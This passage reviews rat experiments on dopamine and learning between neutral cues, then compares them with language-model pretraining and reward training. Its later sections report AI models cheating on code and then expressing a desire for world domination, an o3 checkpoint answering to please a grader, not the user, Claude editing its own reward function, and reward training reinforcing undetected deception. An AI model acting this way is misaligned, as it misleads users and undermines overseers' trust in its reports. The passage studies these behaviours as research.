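Other researchers proposed a simpler explanation: B could have reminded the rat of A during conditioning, so that A directly acquired some of the food's value. The neurons would then be responding to ordinary stored value. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) tested this in *Preconditioned cues have no value* by giving 22 rats levers that played the sounds. Rats normally press a lever to hear a sound that has predicted food, even after the food has become unpleasant, so pressing is a reasonable measure of stored value.

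The rats worked to hear B but not A, although they checked the food cup when they heard A. In a second group of 15 rats, which had the reversed procedure, the rats did press to hear A. The preconditioned sound therefore seems to make rats expect food without making them want to hear the sound itself. This makes the simpler explanation less likely, but it also casts doubt on Sadacca and colleagues' description of the neurons as tracking A's inferred *value*. If rats won't work to hear A, the neurons may have been responding to something other than its value.

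### Restoring a blocked link

A 2017 study from the same laboratory, at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, tested whether dopamine causes learning between neutral cues. The researchers first had to show that prediction errors matter when there is no reward, which they did by combining sensory preconditioning with blocking.

On the first day, the researchers presented cue A followed by sound X 16 times, so the rats learned that A predicted X. On the second day, they presented A together with a new cue, C or D, again followed by X. Since A already predicted X, the rats should learn little about C or D. For comparison, two new cues, E and F, also came before X. Over the next four days, sugar pellets followed X, and the researchers then tested C, D and F alone.

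The researchers controlled the dopamine neurons with *optogenetics*. In 18 rats, a virus made these neurons produce a protein that causes them to fire under blue light, delivered through an implanted optical fibre. In 19 control rats, the virus carried only a fluorescent marker, so the light did not make the neurons fire.

| Second-day trials (eight of each) | Blue light | Later visits to the food cup |
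|---|---|---|
| A and C, then X | First two seconds of X | C: frequent in the stimulated group, infrequent in controls |
| A and D, then X | Two to three minutes after X | D: infrequent in both groups |
| E and F, then X | None | F: frequent in both groups |

The low response to D shows that a neutral cue can block learning about another neutral cue. For learning to occur, two events must happen close together and the second must be somewhat unexpected. The researchers knew of no earlier demonstration of this for neutral cues.

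Stimulation at the start of X restored the link between C and X. The stimulated rats responded more to C than to D, while the controls treated the two alike. The groups' responses to C differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The key statistical test was whether the gap between C and D differed between the groups, and it only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.049, where p is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). The timing control helps, because the same pulse of light a few minutes later had no such effect for D.

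The researchers then checked what the stimulated rats had learned about C. They gave five of them the pellets just before an injection that causes nausea, and gave another five the pellets and the injection about six hours apart. When the rats next heard C, those that had learned to dislike the pellets visited the food cup less. A general value stored for C would not have changed when the rats came to dislike the pellets, so the rats apparently expected the pellets in particular.

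A second experiment tested whether ordinary learning between neutral cues needs dopamine. Seventeen rats had a protein that silences dopamine neurons under green light, and 24 were controls. All the rats experienced cue A followed by cue X and cue B followed by cue Y, 12 times each. The light came on half a second before B ended and stayed on for the first two seconds of Y. Later, X and Y each came before food.

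In the test, the controls responded about equally to A and B. The rats with the silencing protein responded less to B than to A (p = 0.037 for the group difference in this pattern). B's link to Y should have formed while their dopamine neurons were silent. These rats learned normally that Y predicted food, so the light hadn't simply made them ignore Y.

Neither manipulation closely reproduces natural dopamine activity. Two seconds of stimulation is longer than a typical burst, and the light reaches a somewhat random set of neurons. Unexpected neutral cues also normally produce weaker responses than unexpected food. The first experiment therefore shows what dopamine *can* do, and the second shows that some dopamine activity is probably necessary. Neither shows that a burst normally signals a prediction error about neutral cues. Dopamine might instead be a permissive signal, which the brain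 needs in order to store a link but which doesn't determine the link's strength.

### Three tests of whether stimulation adds value

Rats find dopamine stimulation rewarding and will press a lever to get it. A critic could therefore argue that the light in the 2017 study gave value to C, and that this was why the rats visited the food cup. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. Each of their three experiments compared controls with rats whose dopamine neurons responded to blue light.

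The first repeated the blocking task with eight rats in each group and one second of stimulation. The stimulated rats again visited the food cup more during C than during D. But when they could press levers to hear these sounds, they pressed as rarely for C, which had come just before the stimulation, as for D. They pressed more for X, which had come before food, so the lever test could detect value.

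In the second experiment, with 14 rats per group, the two explanations predicted opposite results. In sensory preconditioning, food-cup visits increase with the first several pairings of A and B but decrease if there are many more. The researchers also saw this decrease when they used 48 pairings instead of 12. After that many pairings, the rat is thought to treat "B after A" as a different event from "B alone", so what it later learns about B alone no longer carries over to A.

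They therefore gave the usual 12 pairings and stimulated dopamine neurons at the start of B each time. If the stimulation added value to A, the rats should visit the food cup more during A. If it strengthened the link between A and B, they should behave as if overtrained and visit the cup less. The controls showed normal preconditioning, but the stimulated rats responded no more to A than to the comparison sound and didn't press to hear A.

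That result is clearer evidence against added value than for a stronger link, because the rats would also have stopped responding to A if the stimulation had disrupted learning. Disruption is less likely given the blocking experiments, in which similar stimulation helped rats learn.

The third experiment, with six rats per group, used food throughout. Sound A led to nothing and sound B to food, but when a light, X, came first, A led to food and B to nothing. To predict food, the rats had to treat "X then A" and "X then B" as separate events. Sharpe and colleagues stimulated the dopamine neurons at the start of A and B, but only after X. The stimulated rats learned to tell the trials apart faster than the controls, whereas stimulation that just made X more valuable should have interfered with learning when to expect food. After 280 stimulated trials, they still worked no harder than the controls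 to see X.

We can be less sure that stimulation added no value than that it affected learning. An experiment with 14 animals per group will usually detect a difference only if it exceeds about one standard deviation, and experiments with six or eight per group can miss even larger differences. Stimulation might therefore have added a little value that these tests couldn't detect.

Stimulation can create value in other circumstances. Sharpe and colleagues cite another study in which rats came to work for a cue after researchers had paired it many times with stimulation alone. They suggest that dopamine's effect depends on when it arrives and how long it lasts. A brief burst at the start of a meaningful event may link that event to whatever came before it. Longer release, less closely tied to outside events, may attach value to whatever is present, which could help explain why addictive drugs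 make people crave places and objects they associate with the drugs.

### Dopamine release between neutral cues

If dopamine normally signals errors in predicting neutral cues, its release should depend on how predictable each cue is, even before any reward is given. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in two parts of the striatum in rats while presenting neutral cues in pairs, A before B and C before D.

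In the main group of 14 rats, all four sounds initially produced similar dopamine peaks. The peaks shrank with repetition, as expected if dopamine responds to novelty. But they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which started without warning. The rats had heard all the sounds equally often, so novelty alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers then reversed the order of the sounds for five rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The dopamine responses to B and D immediately returned, although the sounds were familiar. In another six rats, they exchanged the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. B and D still came second, but dopamine rose again, this time over one to three seconds, so the rats must have expected a particular sound after the first one.

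The same recording sites showed the familiar pattern for reward once B started to predict food. One result didn't match Sadacca and colleagues' recordings. In the final test, the six control rats visited the food cup more during A than during C but released about the same amount of dopamine to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that dopamine release in the striatum can differ from the firing of the neurons that supply it. Their sensor may also have missed a small difference. The evidence that dopamine reflects what a rat infers about reward is therefore less consistent than the evidence that it responds to unexpected neutral cues.

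### Sensory errors, inferred value or rewarding novelty

One explanation extends the standard formula from reward to everything the animal can perceive. A theory published in 2018 proposes that dopamine also carries *sensory prediction errors*, differences between what the animal perceives and what it expected, whether or not these have value. For each feature *j* of the world, such as a particular sound, the animal learns *M*(now, *j*), how much of that feature to expect from now on. The error is

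δ*ⱼ* = *fⱼ* + γ*M*(next, *j*) − *M*(now, *j*)

where *fⱼ* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. This is the reward formula with a feature in place of *r*. If the feature is reward itself, the result is the ordinary reward prediction error, so the theory keeps everything that the older account explains.

It also accounts for the blocking experiment. Suppose A predicts X with a strength of 1 and C predicts nothing. Together they predict X with a strength of 1, so the error is zero when X arrives and C does not come to predict X. If stimulation adds 0.5 to the error and the learning rate is 0.2, C's prediction of X rises by 0.1 on the first trial. When X later comes to predict food, C gains value without the rat hearing C again, because the rat works out a cue's value from the features that cue predicts.

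However, the theory has difficulty explaining the result of the nausea test. In the theory's basic form, C predicts X and X predicts the pellets, but C never predicts the pellets. Making the pellets unpleasant away from the training chamber should therefore leave C's value unchanged, but the rats responded to C less. The theory also seems to give a preconditioned cue a value, so it is surprising that rats won't work to hear one.

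Gershman's 2017 account is still based on reward. In his model, the rat tracks how uncertain it is about each value and how those uncertainties are related. When A comes before B and no reward arrives, the standard reward prediction error is zero only if *V*(A) = γ*V*(B). The rat may know neither value, but it learns that they should be nearly equal. If food later follows B, the rat should raise its estimate for both. For example, if the learning rate is 0.2 for B and, through this connection, 0.1 for A, a prediction error of 1 raises B's value by 0.2 and A's by 0.1, even though A is absent. Simulations of this model reproduce the higher dopamine response to A that Sadacca and colleagues found.

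The model can also explain blocking between neutral cues. If the rat has learned that A's value equals γ times X's, and then learns that A's and C's values add up to γ times X's, C's value must be zero. Blocking alone therefore doesn't favour sensory errors over inferred value.

The stimulation experiments are harder for this account to explain. In Gershman's equations, the connection between two cues' values depends mainly on how the cues occur together, not on the size of the error. An artificial burst of dopamine should therefore change the value of the cues before it instead of linking them to the next sound. Sharpe and colleagues found the link but no sign of the change in value. The account also predicts that A gains value while B comes before food, but the lever test in *Preconditioned cues have no value* did not find this.

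A third possibility is that novelty is rewarding. New sounds might contain useful information, so an animal could treat them as a small reward. Dopamine responses to supposedly neutral cues would then be ordinary reward prediction errors.

This could explain why dopamine neurons respond to new sounds, but it doesn't explain why rats respond more to A than to C in the probe test, since B and D were equally new. Costa and colleagues add that if B had been rewarding, A should have produced more dopamine as the rats learned that B followed it, just as a cue for food does. Instead, the response to A fell. Their reversal experiment is also hard to explain by novelty, because it restored the response to sounds the rats already knew well.

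A related proposal is that dopamine signals *salience*, meaning how much an event stands out, which controls how closely the animal attends and how fast it learns. Stimulation at the start of X could have helped rats learn about C by making X more noticeable. If so, the stimulated rats should have been faster to learn afterwards that X predicts food, but they weren't. Costa and colleagues consider their results compatible with a broad idea of salience that includes unexpectedness. But the brain can only tell that an event is unexpected by comparing it with a prediction, so the two proposals overlap.

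### Errors in predicting actions

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) reports another dopamine signal that doesn't depend on reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine in the rearmost part of the striatum, called the tail, and in the ventral striatum, where reward errors are prominent.

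The *action prediction error* is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. It doesn't depend on whether the animal gets a reward. Suppose a mouse almost always goes left after low tones, so that the sound predicts the movement with a strength of 0.9. Going left then produces an error of 0.1. If an unfamiliar sound predicts the same movement with a strength of 0.1, the error is 0.9.

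Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This rise shrank as they learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its last response to the same sound, and larger when white noise replaced the usual cue. Unexpectedly large or small rewards didn't significantly change dopamine in the tail, though they did change it in the ventral striatum.

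The signal also affected learning. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply this region learned more slowly and reached a lower final score. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release there as the mice responded to a sound, the mice became more likely to respond to that sound in the same way in future. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no clear effect on their choices.

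An animal that learned only from action errors would repeat whatever it happened to do, right or wrong. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, reward errors first make the correct response more common. Action errors, which contain no information about reward, then strengthen that response into a habit through repetition.

This supports the general claim that dopamine can drive learning without reward, but it doesn't settle the dispute over sensory preconditioning. The neurons that supply dopamine to the tail of the striatum mostly lie outside the ventral tegmental area, and their signal relates to the animal's own movements. Different groups of dopamine neurons may signal different errors, so a finding about one group may not apply to another.

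### What remains in dispute

The experiments give good evidence that brief dopamine activity can support learning between neutral cues. Stimulating dopamine neurons restored this learning in two separate groups of rats, silencing the neurons weakened it, and dopamine release changed with the cues' predictability. However, all the experiments come from one laboratory, the groups were often small, and several key results barely reached statistical significance. Replication by researchers who favour the reward account would strengthen the case.

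There is much less agreement about what the activity encodes. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) accept that the original reward account is probably too simple, but defend a modified form of prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa go further and argue that some findings, including learning without any reinforcement, can't be reconciled with the standard framework, and that the field is probably moving to a new one. Costa also led the 2025 recordings, so he is a participant in the dispute.

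Support for the reward account has continued to grow. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) discusses experiments in which Qian, Burrell and colleagues changed how reliably cues predicted reward. Dopamine responses followed the reward prediction error calculated from the animal's beliefs about its current situation. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, describe another study as confirming that dopamine drives learning through this error and not simply by making the reward seem better. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports mouse data, first posted in October 2025, suggesting that a circuit of just two types of neuron can compute the error.

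These findings are compatible with the experiments on neutral cues. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that dopamine mostly follows the simple reward model in tasks that such a model can solve. If every surprise in a task concerns reward, the task can't show whether dopamine also responds to other surprises. Evidence that dopamine signals reward errors therefore counts against the sensory theory only if we assume that dopamine can signal just one kind of error.

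In stimulation experiments, the pulse of light carries no information about which sound is playing, yet the rats linked C to X in particular. The identity of X must have come from other brain activity at that moment, with dopamine strengthening the connection. Natural dopamine bursts might work the same way, as a general signal to learn from the present event, or they might also encode which event was unexpected. Stimulation can't distinguish these possibilities, but researchers could record many dopamine neurons at once during preconditioning and test whether their combined activity reveals which neutral cue surprised the rat.

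## Where the comparison between dopamine and language-model training holds and fails

A rat that checks the food cup when it hears a sound that never came before food is a little like a language model that behaves in a way nobody rewarded. In both cases, something learned earlier seems to carry the effect of a later reward into a new situation. As an argument, the comparison has two premises and a conclusion:

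1. An agent can learn which things go together from prediction errors, without receiving any reward.
2. A later reward acts through these learned links, so it also changes responses that it never followed.
3. The agent's history of rewards therefore can't explain its behaviour by itself, and may leave much of it unexplained.

The researchers who tested the rats were writing about brains. Even if their argument is right about rats, applying it to language models is an inference that only experiments on models can confirm or refute.

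### Learning without reward

The stimulation experiments on rats come from one laboratory, but a drug study at the University of New South Wales found related evidence. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) gave rats a drug that blocks one of two types of dopamine receptor, then presented pairs of neutral cues. Later they followed one cue of the pair with a mild foot shock and measured how much the rats feared the other. Blocking either type of receptor weakened the rats' learning of the link between the cues, which extends the evidence beyond experiments with food. But a drug acts for much longer than a burst of dopamine, so the result can't show what the bursts signal.

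Gershman's rival account, in which the rat learns that two cues must have equal value, is compatible with the first premise because the rat would still learn a link before receiving any reward. The link would be between the cues' values rather than between the sounds themselves.

For a language model, the premise is true by design, because the prediction rule uses only the next token of a text. The rule also matches a policy gradient that scores every token in the text +1, so one could call it reward learning, but that would make the premise false only as a matter of wording. The difference that matters for dispositions is that nobody judges the model's own conduct in pretraining.

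### Reward that acts through a link

Two experiments on language models resemble sensory preconditioning, though each lacks one element of it. Minder and colleagues tested a character written into the corpus, and Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat.

| | Rat | Character in the corpus | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned link | Sound A comes before sound B | The character's voice goes with a set of values | People who cheat are more often malicious |
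| Later training on one part | Food follows B | Imitation of the character's answers, with one value left out | Reward for cheating |
| Other part appears | Rat checks the food cup during A | Model cites the missing value | Model expresses a desire for world domination |
| Missing element | None | Reward | A test that changes the link |

Minder and colleagues controlled whether the model learned the link, since a model that had never seen the character's comments never cited the missing value. But they then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not reward. Anthropic used reward, but it is only a plausible guess that web text teaches a link between cheating and malice. The Pangolin experiment combined documents with reward, but it rewarded the same behaviour that the documents described. It shows that documents can make a behaviour common enough for reward to reinforce, not that rewarding one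 behaviour can bring out another.

A closer counterpart would control the link and also use reward. Suppose researchers train two copies of a model on documents about an assistant that writes short sentences. In the first copy's documents the assistant admits its mistakes, and in the second copy's it hides them. The researchers then reward both copies for short sentences, on tasks where no mistakes come up. If this widened the difference in how often the copies admit mistakes, the reward must have acted through the link the documents created between short sentences and admitting or hiding mistakes.

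In the study of opening tokens, Wang and colleagues compare a word such as "chicken" that comes to set off reasoning to the bell in Pavlov's experiment, which made dogs salivate after it had repeatedly accompanied food. Both cues are arbitrary, but food makes a dog salivate without any training, and nothing in Olmo's midtraining played that role. The model learned that one kind of text follows another, so sensory preconditioning seems a closer parallel than Pavlov's experiment.

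A model can learn a link without tending to use it, just as a rat can know that A leads to B without showing it. In one experiment, removing "okay" from Olmo's midtraining data cut the probability that it would write "Okay" after its usual blank line from 15% to about one in two million, but the model still reasoned when given the word. Reward training mostly changed how often the model produced this cue. Supplying the cue to the model before reward training gave the same accuracy as about 100 steps of that training.

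The cue's effect also depended on its position. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, Olmo solved about 70% of the MATH-500 problems. When the word started a later paragraph, Olmo solved 23–30%, fewer than the 38% it solved without the word. Rats can also respond differently to a sound depending on what came before it. But this resemblance is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because any learner that uses context could show it.

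In the tests of o3 by Højmark and colleagues, reward training came first and the documents about what graders like came afterwards. This is the reverse of the order in preconditioning. It corresponds to second-order conditioning in rats, which the standard reward account explains easily.

The o3 tests are more like the nausea test, in which rats responded less to C once they had learned to dislike the pellets. The late o3 checkpoint also changed its behaviour when it learned something new about the grader, without receiving any new reward. A fixed value stored for each action would not produce that change. This suggests that reward training taught the model something more flexible than habits, though Højmark and colleagues don't draw the comparison with rats.

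A rat responds to A only if it experienced both the early pairing and the later food, so the experiment can't show that learned structure matters more than reward. The two interact, as in the example of the fawning servants. The experimenters also designed the task so that A never came before food. Outside the laboratory, many of the cues that matter to a rat do have consequences, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a rat's ordinary behaviour depends on links like the one it learned in the early pairing.

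### One teaching signal or two objectives

Language-model training keeps prediction and reward separate. One program compares the model's predictions with text, and another scores its answers, usually at a later stage. In a rat, the same dopamine neurons may signal errors in predicting both a reward's value and its sensory features. Some of these neurons fire when an expected reward changes size, and also when it changes flavour but keeps its value.

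Silencing a rat's dopamine neurons could disrupt both predictive and reward learning, while a language-model developer can leave out the reward stage. This makes language models better suited than rats to an experiment that separates prediction from reward. The separation isn't complete, though, because both objectives change the same weights, and reward training can damage what the model learned from text.

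The two systems may also differ in how much information an error carries. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prediction error is a list of 50,000 numbers, positive for the token in the text and negative for all the others. A dopamine burst may be closer to a single number that reaches many cells at once, like the pulse of light in the stimulation experiments.

The 2018 theory of sensory prediction errors gives each sensory feature its own error. Its simulations add these errors together because nobody knows which neurons would carry which feature. If a rat expects sound B but hears sound D, the errors are −1 for B and +1 for D. They sum to zero, the same as if the rat had heard B. But Costa and colleagues saw dopamine rise after this kind of exchange. The theory assumes that negative errors count for only a quarter as much as positive ones in learning. If the same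 weighting applied to dopamine release, the sum would be +0.75, which fits the rise but would be the same for any unexpected sound.

If dopamine carries only a total like this, it works more like the number *A* in a policy gradient than like a prediction error in a language model. Rats would then learn the kind of thing that models learn in pretraining, but by a rule closer to the one developers use in reward fine-tuning. This is speculative, because a pattern across many dopamine neurons could still identify the sound.

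### Predictions that are already behaviour

Sharpe and colleagues point out that a rat's behaviour doesn't visibly change while it is learning that A leads to B. The rat starts checking the food cup during A only after B has come to signal food. A language model doesn't need this second step. Once it has learned that an insult often follows an insult, it will tend to write one when someone insults it.

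In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) considers the main difference between language models and brains to be that pretraining turns observations directly into actions. When a text continues with the letter "a", pretraining makes the model output "a" in that context. A person's brain also predicts what it will see and hear, but predicting someone else's words doesn't make the person say them. Byrnes argues that people imitate others only when they want to. For example, people are more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does.

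Byrnes illustrates the difference with Ahmed, a man queuing for ice cream. By watching Ahmed, you learn that joining the queue leads to ice cream, but this gives you a reason to join only if you already like ice cream. Byrnes says that watching teaches you what *is* and not what you *ought* to do. The link between A and B seems to be knowledge of what *is*. Hungry rats use it to look for food, but they don't press a lever to hear A.

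The closest animal counterpart to a language model's imitation may be the action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice, which strengthens an action through repetition alone. But this error concerns the mouse's own movements, so it resembles training a model to predict its own outputs more than training it to predict what people write.

The comparison with rats therefore understates how predictive training can affect a language model's behavior. A rat's learned associations affect its food-seeking only once something has value, whereas a model's can produce flattery, apologies or threats before any reward training. This also complicates the proposed experiment with short sentences, because training on the documents alone might change how often each copy of the model admits its mistakes. The researchers would have to test both copies before and after the reward stage.

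### Values that people's rewards had already shaped

Unlike the loudspeaker sounds in the rat experiments, the text that a language model learns to predict comes largely from people, whose own rewards and punishments helped shape what they wrote. Someone who has burned their tongue on soup may advise others to let it cool, and a model that predicts this advice learns the caution without being burned. In Byrnes's account, a model that learns human-like behaviour also acquires human-like desires, habits and beliefs, because they underlie that behaviour.

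A model can therefore learn through prediction a disposition that the people it imitates learned through reward. Any mannerism that Olmo 3 copied from DeepSeek R1 had a similar origin, but a developer designed R1's reward. No one designed or recorded the rewards that shaped the people who wrote web text. If a model learns to value approval by predicting people who value it, removing every reward stage from its training would not remove the influence of the rewards that shaped those people.

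The copy is imperfect, partly because text is a poor sample of how people behave. Byrnes notes that the text includes fiction and data dumps, and that a model may generalise from it in ways a person wouldn't. The copy also lacks whatever maintained the original value. Someone who gets ill from the soup will probably stop recommending it. A model can't get ill, so it will keep recommending the soup unless its context or training data mentions the illness.

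One objection is that people also acquire many of their values through language, by absorbing ideas their society has built up over generations. If so, predicting text is closer to human value learning than the comparison with rats suggests. Byrnes replies that people take up their culture's values because innate social drives make them want to fit in. On his view, a language model may express the same value as a child without having had a motive to adopt it, as the child did.

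### Drives that come before learning

According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem resembles a neural network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and reward signals that guide learning.

Sharpe and colleagues restricted the rats' food before playing the first neutral sounds, so the animals were hungry throughout the experiments, including while they learned the links between the sounds. A network with random weights has no comparable drive when pretraining begins. "Learning without reward" therefore means different things in the two cases. The rat gets no food during this learning but already has needs, whereas reward has not yet had any effect on the model.

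Animals also learn and act at the same time. *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting are separate in an agent whose training has ended, but not in one that keeps learning, as people do. A rat that explores because it is hungry finds out more about places that might contain food, so its drives influence which links it learns. A language model has no such influence over its pretraining corpus. Experimenters make rats learn links first and receive reward later, and developers impose the same order on models.

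### Reward as a teacher

If reward acts partly through what an agent already knows, the agent's values may not match the reward. Turner (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

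In one of his examples, you eat pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward in your brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "It'll be fun to see my friends" and "The shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if you were having them. Similarly, if someone presses a button whenever a robot puts away trash, training strengthens whatever makes the robot recognise trash and pick it up. A clever robot might later discover what the button does and still leave it alone, because pressing it could turn the robot into one that no longer cares about putting away trash.

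Turner disputes the common reply that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that get high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. He also cites evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about doing so.

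The rat experiments support Turner's conclusion, but they also involve a kind of learning missing from his examples. If reward only strengthened whatever led up to it, a rat would ignore cue A, which was never present when food arrived. The review article *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) describes the response to A as evidence of a mental map of how cues are related. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, so it isn't meant to explain an animal with such a map.

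This limit also matters for Turner's argument that your learning algorithm doesn't force you to become a drug addict, because it can't reinforce taking a drug you never try. Someone who has read that a drug is pleasant can decide to look for it. Similarly, a language model's pretraining data includes a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model. He has since accepted that such a model already has a concept of reward, which training could reinforce.

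The tests of o3 suggest that this can happen. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 when stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

The tests are evidence against the idea that reward training leaves a model indifferent to its grader, but they don't fully contradict Turner. Højmark and colleagues' definition includes models that want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against focusing only on AIs that care about reward, because similar motivations are about as plausible. Turner points to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude edited its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. A model can therefore care what a grader thinks without trying to raise the reward number by any available means.

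### Shards and their contexts

Turner and Quintin Pope have also applied the idea of reward as a teacher to people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. For example, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "friendship" shard that activates in similar situations.

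ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that this emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make values less dependent on particular contexts. The nausea test could be an example of such an influence, because an illness outside the training chamber changed how the rats responded to a sound inside it. Someone who learns that a friend has been lying may also rethink the whole friendship without having a bad experience in each context.

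Shard theory starts from predictive processing as well as reinforcement learning, so it could probably account for these cases. It needs a larger change to fit language models. Much of their behaviour depends on context, as the theory implies, but many of the influences on that behaviour exist in the base model, before any reward training. A better version for language models might be that pretraining creates most of the shards and reward fine-tuning changes their strength.

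### Imitation without human drives

Byrnes expects imitation to keep a model's conduct close to that of people, and reward training to weaken this effect. He estimates that about 99% of the explanation for a current model's skilled output is that people would write something similar. In his partly made-up example, a network with random weights has a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of producing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on feedback to 1%, and RLVR to 30%.

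On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in this example, or about 95%. But the reward stages raise the model's success rate from almost nothing to nearly a third, which a user would notice. The scale is even less suitable for dispositions, because a fifty-fold increase in flattery is less than two factors of ten but can greatly change a model's character.

A reader makes a similar objection in the comments on Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). The reader argues that pretraining supplies a huge number of facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, that have almost no bearing on whether a model is safe. The model's goals might take very little information to specify, and reward training might set them. Byrnes replies that pretraining affects goals too. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to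 put on a coat, and if the model can use tools, that plan can become a real action. But he agrees that he can't say from first principles how quickly reward training would dilute the good conduct a model learned earlier.

He does predict the direction of change. In human writing, kind people usually stay kind when circumstances change, so pretraining gives a model mostly sincere kindness, and a lot of incoherent and grumpy behaviour. RLHF removes much of the bad behaviour but doesn't separate lasting kindness from kindness that would end when betrayal became advantageous. RLVR then reinforces whatever succeeds, including deception that the checker misses. The o3 results fit this prediction, though GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating may not.

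In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the prediction to superintelligent AI. He argues that such a system would have to choose its actions for their consequences, which would make it ruthless unless its designers found a way to prevent that. A commenter replies that a system trained first to imitate humans and then with rewards might instead pursue human-like goals, because it started from human behaviour.

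Byrnes answers by imagining many language models in a sealed virtual world, doing research for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that they would have to choose which new ideas to keep by their consequences, and that this process would eventually replace what they had learned from people. The commenter points out that people also choose ideas for their consequences, and that social instincts keep most people from becoming ruthless. The dispute is partly about whether kindness copied from text could prevent ruthlessness as an innate drive does.

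The best available evidence on how copied values fade comes from the chemistry training by Minder and colleagues. After that training, the models that had seen the character's comments from the start still had a lead. But it trained the models to imitate harmless answers, which put much less pressure on those values than rewarding success by any means would.
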